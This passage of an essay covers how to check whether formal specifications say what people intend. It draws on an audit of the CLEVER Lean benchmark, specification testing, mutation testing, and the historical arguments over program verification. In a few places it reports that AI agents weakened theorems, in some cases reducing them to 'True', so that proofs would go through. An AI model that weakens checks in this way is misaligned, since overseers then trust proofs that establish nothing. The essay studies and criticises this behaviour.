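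| Missing condition | 8 | a program may drop repeated elements |
| Impossible demands on invalid inputs | 7 | a list whose length is a negative number |
| Missing special case | 4 | the empty string |

The error in the missing-condition example is the same as leaving out condition (2). In four other entries, a program could satisfy the reference specification by returning an empty result. Several reference specifications were wrong because subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

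The second kind of error is easy to make in Lean. One entry asks for the remainder when 2ⁿ is divided by p, which makes sense only if p is positive:

```
intended:   if p > 0,  then result = 2^n mod p
written:    p > 0      and  result = 2^n mod p
```

When p is 0, the intended specification requires nothing, but the written one requires 0 > 0. No result can meet that requirement, so no program can satisfy the written specification for every input.

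An error rate of one in two is alarming for such small functions, but these reference specifications had barely been used. CLEVER included a complete correctness proof for only four entries, which left little chance to discover the mistakes. Specifications that developers have used for years, such as CompCert's, probably have a much lower error rate, but one that an agent wrote last week has had no more use than CLEVER's.

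Other checks used weaker methods and found fewer errors. Sosso and colleagues report that another team tested CLEVER's specifications on generated inputs and flagged 18 entries, 16 of them because the specification required too little. In their own earlier experiments, Sosso and colleagues gave AI provers the specifications and programs from CLEVER and a second benchmark, Verina, and asked only for proofs. This exposed faults in 17 of 49 CLEVER entries but only 6 of 189 Verina entries. Some of these faults were in the programs. The Verina figure is encouraging, but attempting a proof is a poor way to find a specification that requires too little.

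In the main audit, 81 entries had flawed specifications. For 34 of them, Claude wrote a program and proved it correct against the flawed specification, and Lean accepted all 34 proofs. This happened on 13 of the 17 entries where the error weakened the specification, and on 21 of the other 64.

The problem becomes more urgent as models get better at proofs. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave GPT-5.4 another set of 423 Lean specifications and allowed up to fifty calls to the model for each. The model produced a program with a valid proof for 95% of them. Yao took the specifications as given, so the 95% may include programs that satisfy their specification but don't do what somebody wanted.

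### When both readings are reasonable

On thirteen further entries, the reference was reasonable, but no agent ever wrote a specification equivalent to it. In one of them, the task is to return only the positive numbers in a list. For the input [3, −1, 2], the reference accepts both [3, 2] and [2, 3] because it ignores order. The agents' specifications required the original order, so they accepted only [3, 2]. The English description supports either reading, but a scoring system that requires equivalence marks the agents' version as wrong.

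The task in another entry is to find a root of a polynomial whose highest power is odd. The agents required an exact root, while the reference accepted a close approximation. An exact root isn't always possible, because the function has to return a fraction and no fraction is a root of x³ + 2. The description didn't mention approximation, so the agents had no way to know it was allowed.

Sosso and colleagues tried to close the gap with better instructions, then asked Claude for every reasonable reading of 105 entries. It wrote 290 specifications, of which 15 matched the reference. Over all its runs, Claude wrote a valid specification for 159 of the 161 entries, by the agents' own judgement, but proved only 67 equivalent to the reference. Most of the difference comes from errors in the references.

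Equivalence can also succeed when it should fail. CLEVER's test has this form:

```
for every program f:
    f satisfies A on every input   if and only if   f satisfies B on every input
```

If A and B each require something impossible for some input, as the remainder specification does at p = 0, then no program satisfies either. Both sides of the statement are then false for every f, so the statement is true even if A and B have nothing else in common. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Comparing the specifications separately for each input and output would avoid the problem.

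Theorem's translation of a textbook from Rocq to Lean avoided the problem of ambiguity, because each Rocq statement has an exact meaning. An English sentence can often be read in more than one way, so a failure to prove two formal versions of it equivalent may mean only that somebody still has to decide which reading is intended.

### Testing a specification

Developers can test a specification much as they test a program. For a sort, they might choose the input [2, 1, 2] and evaluate the conditions on several possible outputs:

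| Output | Correct? | Condition (1) | Conditions (1) and (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 2] | yes | accepts | accept |
| [2, 1, 2] | no | rejects | reject |
| [1, 2] | no | accepts | reject |
| [] | no | accepts | reject |

A specification requires too much if it rejects a correct output and too little if it accepts a wrong one. Finding a missing condition therefore requires testing the specification on wrong outputs. Ordinary test suites contain mostly correct outputs, so they will not expose the omission.

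Testing works well for mistakes in Lean notation, since a misplaced parenthesis often changes the answer on a simple example. It does not help with cases that nobody thinks to try, and somebody has to know the right answer for each test. A computer also can't evaluate every specification directly. A condition that begins "for every whole number" may need infinitely many checks, so developers have to restrict it to a finite range or rewrite it.

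If a program for the job already exists, developers can run it on many inputs and check that the specification allows each output, as in the contest that exposed 259 errors in an AI-written semantics of Solidity. Few ways of checking a definition of an existing language or processor take less work. Tolmach and Klaus add that a formal model, once built, can also serve as a reference for testing later versions of the program.

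Matching a specification to an old program copies the program's bugs and can turn accidental behavior into requirements. Suppose an old sorting routine puts people of the same age in the reverse of their input order. A specification that matches it exactly rules out every stable sort, although users may never have wanted the reversal.

### Proving theorems about the specification

Developers can also prove general facts about a specification before anyone writes the program. Let Spec(x, y) mean that y is an acceptable output for x. Three simple theorems are:

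```
satisfiable:     for every valid x, some y has Spec(x, y)
not vacuous:     for every valid x, some y does not have Spec(x, y)
deterministic:   if Spec(x, y) and Spec(x, y′), then y = y′
```

Trying to prove the first theorem would expose the problems with the remainder specification at p = 0 and with NaN. The second theorem rules out specifications like the 1,091 statements that agents had reduced to `True` in the translation of CompCert.

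The third claim, that each input has only one acceptable output, is the most useful for sorting. With condition (1) alone it is false, since [] and [1, 2, 2] are both acceptable outputs for [2, 1, 2]. With both conditions it is true for lists of integers, and its proof shows that the specification isn't missing any condition on the output. For people sorted by age it is false again, because Ana and Cem can appear in either order. The developer then has to decide whether that order matters.

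Some specifications should allow several outputs. C leaves the order of evaluation in `a() + b() + c()` open, so a deterministic semantics for C would be wrong. In such cases, developers can prove a weaker theorem than determinism. For a program that sorts people by age, for instance, they can prove that any two acceptable outputs differ only in the order of people of the same age.

A specification can pass all three checks and still be wrong. If somebody writes ≥ instead of ≤ in condition (1), the specification describes descending order, which is satisfiable, not vacuous and, for integers, deterministic. A cipher specification that says to shift letters in the wrong direction also passes all three checks.

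Fonseca and colleagues also recommend proving something about a program that uses the specification. To prove that a program finds the median of a list by sorting it and taking the middle element, a developer needs to know that the sorted list contains the same elements as the original. Condition (1) doesn't guarantee this, so the proof fails and exposes the missing condition. People who use CompCert's semantics of C to prove C programs correct check the semantics in the same way. The method finds only the gaps that affect the second program's proof. The median proof wouldn't reveal a missing stability condition, because the median doesn't depend on the order of equal elements.

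### Breaking the program on purpose

*Mutation testing* starts from a program that meets its specification. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as deleting a line or replacing < with ≤, and the developer sees whether the changed program still passes. Richard De Millo and Richard Lipton, two well-known critics of program verification, helped develop the method in the 1970s to measure the quality of test suites. It works equally well on specifications:

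| Change to a stable sort | (1) | (1) and (2) | (1), (2) and stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return an empty list | passes | fails | fails |
| Drop repeated elements | passes | fails | fails |
| Swap equal items when merging two halves | passes | passes | fails |
| Sort the list twice | passes | passes | passes |

If a changed program passes, the developer has to find out why. The third row shows that the first two conditions don't require stability. The last change affects only the running time, which the developer may not care about.

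A small change to the code may break the old proof even though the new program still meets the specification, so a broken proof alone doesn't show a violation. A tool should therefore look for an input on which the changed program violates the specification, or let an agent attempt a new proof.

Mutation is good at finding conditions that a programmer implemented but nobody specified. If a server contains code to discard duplicate requests, and the proof still succeeds after somebody deletes that code, the specification doesn't require the server to discard them. But if both the programmer and whoever wrote the specification forgot about duplicates, there is no code to delete, so mutation will not reveal the gap.

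### Second specifications and human readers

The CLEVER audit is good evidence for having somebody else write a second specification. It exposed 80 faulty references, while generated tests flagged only 18 entries. It was also cheap, since a typical attempt with Claude cost $0.25 to write a specification and $1.17 to try the proof.

However, two authors can make the same mistake. In three cases, an agent's specification was equivalent to a faulty reference because it contained the same error. The examples in the problem statement would have exposed one of these errors, but the agent had seen only the description. Different models, or a model and a person, are less likely to share a misunderstanding, but if the English text they all read omits a requirement, every specification may omit it too.

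When two specifications differ, an agent can often produce a small example of the difference. A customer who can't read Lean can still say whether the positive numbers in [3, −1, 2] must come out as [3, 2] or whether [2, 3] is also acceptable. Sosso and colleagues propose making this a regular step, in which a model looks for different readings of the description and resolves them one at a time until only one remains.

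Someone who knows the program's purpose should still read the whole specification, because they can notice omissions that a comparison with the program would miss. For example, if neither the specification nor the program covers duplicate requests, comparing them won't reveal the gap. Specifications are usually much shorter than programs, so reading one in full is often practical.

But people are bad at noticing small errors in formulas, even short ones. Suppose a specification for sorting requires the same elements, and ascending order if there are at least two of them:

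```
written:    sameElements ∧ length ≥ 2 → ascending
intended:   sameElements ∧ (length ≥ 2 → ascending)
in Lean:    (sameElements ∧ length ≥ 2) → ascending
```

In Lean, "and" (∧) binds more tightly than "if … then" (→), so the line as written requires ascending order only when the output contains the right elements. A program that returns the empty list for [2, 1] passes, because its output has the wrong elements and the ordering requirement doesn't apply. A reader who knows the intended meaning will probably read the line that way.

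Reviewers should read a specification's text alongside a few outputs it accepts, a few it rejects, and any theorems proved about it. Printing formulas with every parenthesis in place also helps.

### The argument that proof cannot reach intentions

These methods compare the specification with something else, such as an example, a program or a reader's understanding, but none of them proves that the specification expresses what people want. The 1977 version of *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, opens with a question that the logician J. Barkley Rosser asked about any precise definition of an intuitive idea: "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" This cannot be proved, because a proof needs a precise statement on both sides and the intuitive idea is not one.

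De Millo, Lipton and Perlis based a practical objection on this in the 1979 version. They argued that many real programs need very complicated specifications and keep changing, and that nobody would read and discuss proofs about programs. They also denied that success with small algorithms would carry over to large systems, because an airline's booking system, for example, is not a collection of problems like sorting, whose proofs are short and interesting.

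The paper caused a fierce dispute. Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of mathematical methods in programming, called the 1977 version "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Leslie Lamport, who works on distributed systems, replied in a letter that whether a theorem follows from its axioms should not be settled by election. His reply answers the argument about social acceptance but not Rosser's question about choosing the theorem. Decades later, when the computer scientist Harry Lewis included the paper in a book of classic papers, a colleague of his objected to its "polemical overreach" (Lipton 2019, *A Polemical Overreach?*).

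Recto (2020), in *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses*, thinks CompCert and seL4 show that the earlier paper was too pessimistic, though it was right to question the step from toy programs to real systems. This is a fair assessment, since CompCert disproves the claim that large programs can't be verified. But a C compiler is a favourable case, because the language changes slowly and many people have studied its definition, whereas a booking system's requirements may change every month.

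### The argument that proof cannot reach the physical world

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a different objection in "The Limits of Correctness" (1985). In 1960, an American early-warning radar station in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack after its radar detected the rising moon. Smith argued that a proof would not have prevented this. Programmers and specification writers both work from a simplified model of the world. Mathematics can relate the program to that model, but there is no comparable theory of how the model relates to the world. If the model doesn't include the moon, a program can match its specification perfectly and still raise the alarm.

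In "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer distinguished a program as a mathematical object, about which one can prove theorems, from a program running on a physical machine. Fetzer argued that people can learn only from observation what a real processor does when it executes an instruction, because this is a matter of cause and effect. They can therefore never prove with certainty that a running program will behave correctly.

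Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal that had published Fetzer's article, calling it ill-informed and dangerous. Critics replied that people who verify programs had never claimed to prove facts about physical machines. Tony Hoare, whose work Fetzer had targeted, wrote in 1969 that even with proofs of the program, the compiler and the hardware design, the reliability of the electronics would still limit confidence in the results. Engineers' calculations of the loads on a bridge also rely on a model of steel, and they are still useful.

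Fetzer was right about what a proof can establish, but this is no reason to give up proofs, as his critics argued. People therefore have to check the model by other means. CompCert's machine definitions are such a model, and testing on real processors would have exposed many of the mistakes in them. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* (2026) lists ways to reduce the remaining risk that a chip fails: testing it under stress in the factory, testing it again during use, and adding circuits that detect errors.

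A test on the real machine can expose wrong assumptions about the processor, network and operating system, because it runs on the actual ones. Tests have no such advantage in checking what the customer intended, because the person who decides what result a test should expect can misunderstand the customer just as a specification's author can.

### Gavran's reassessment

In 2026, Gavran revisited the objections of 1979. He accepts that translating informal requirements into a formal specification is unreliable and that no proof covers this step. But newer tools help. Quint, for example, is a specification language that lets people try out unusual cases interactively before they commit to a definition.

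The 1979 paper also argued that a specification is worth having only if it is independent of the program, and that in practice developers change both together. Gavran finds this argument weak because a disagreement between the specification and the program is useful: it forces a person to decide which one to change. This reply is convincing as long as a person makes the decision, but the agents that weakened theorems in CertiCoq and Axon resolved such conflicts by themselves, in favour of the program.

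AI has most weakened the prediction that automatic verification was out of reach. Gavran's example is a recent AI-assisted proof of the safety of Ben-Or's protocol, which lets computers agree on a value even if some of them fail.

The 1979 paper warns that a stamp reading "VERIFIED" would make people careless. Gavran is less worried. He thinks this warning assumes the worst about engineers. He may be right about engineers who wrote the specification themselves, but many people now receive both a program and its proof from an agent, and they may look only at the stamp.

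Gavran thinks the strongest objection is that reliability depends on much more than verification. Engineers also reuse designs that have worked before, review each other's work, add independent safeguards and weigh costs. He agrees, but adds that the critics considered only complete verification. A team that specifies one important property and tries to prove it may find mistakes in its design, even if it doesn't finish the proof.

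Complete verification isn't a meaningful goal for some software. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define what an engine must do, but no formula determines whether a seat is comfortable. Similarly, one could prove that a program never deletes a photograph without asking first, but finding out whether people understand the question requires watching them use the program.
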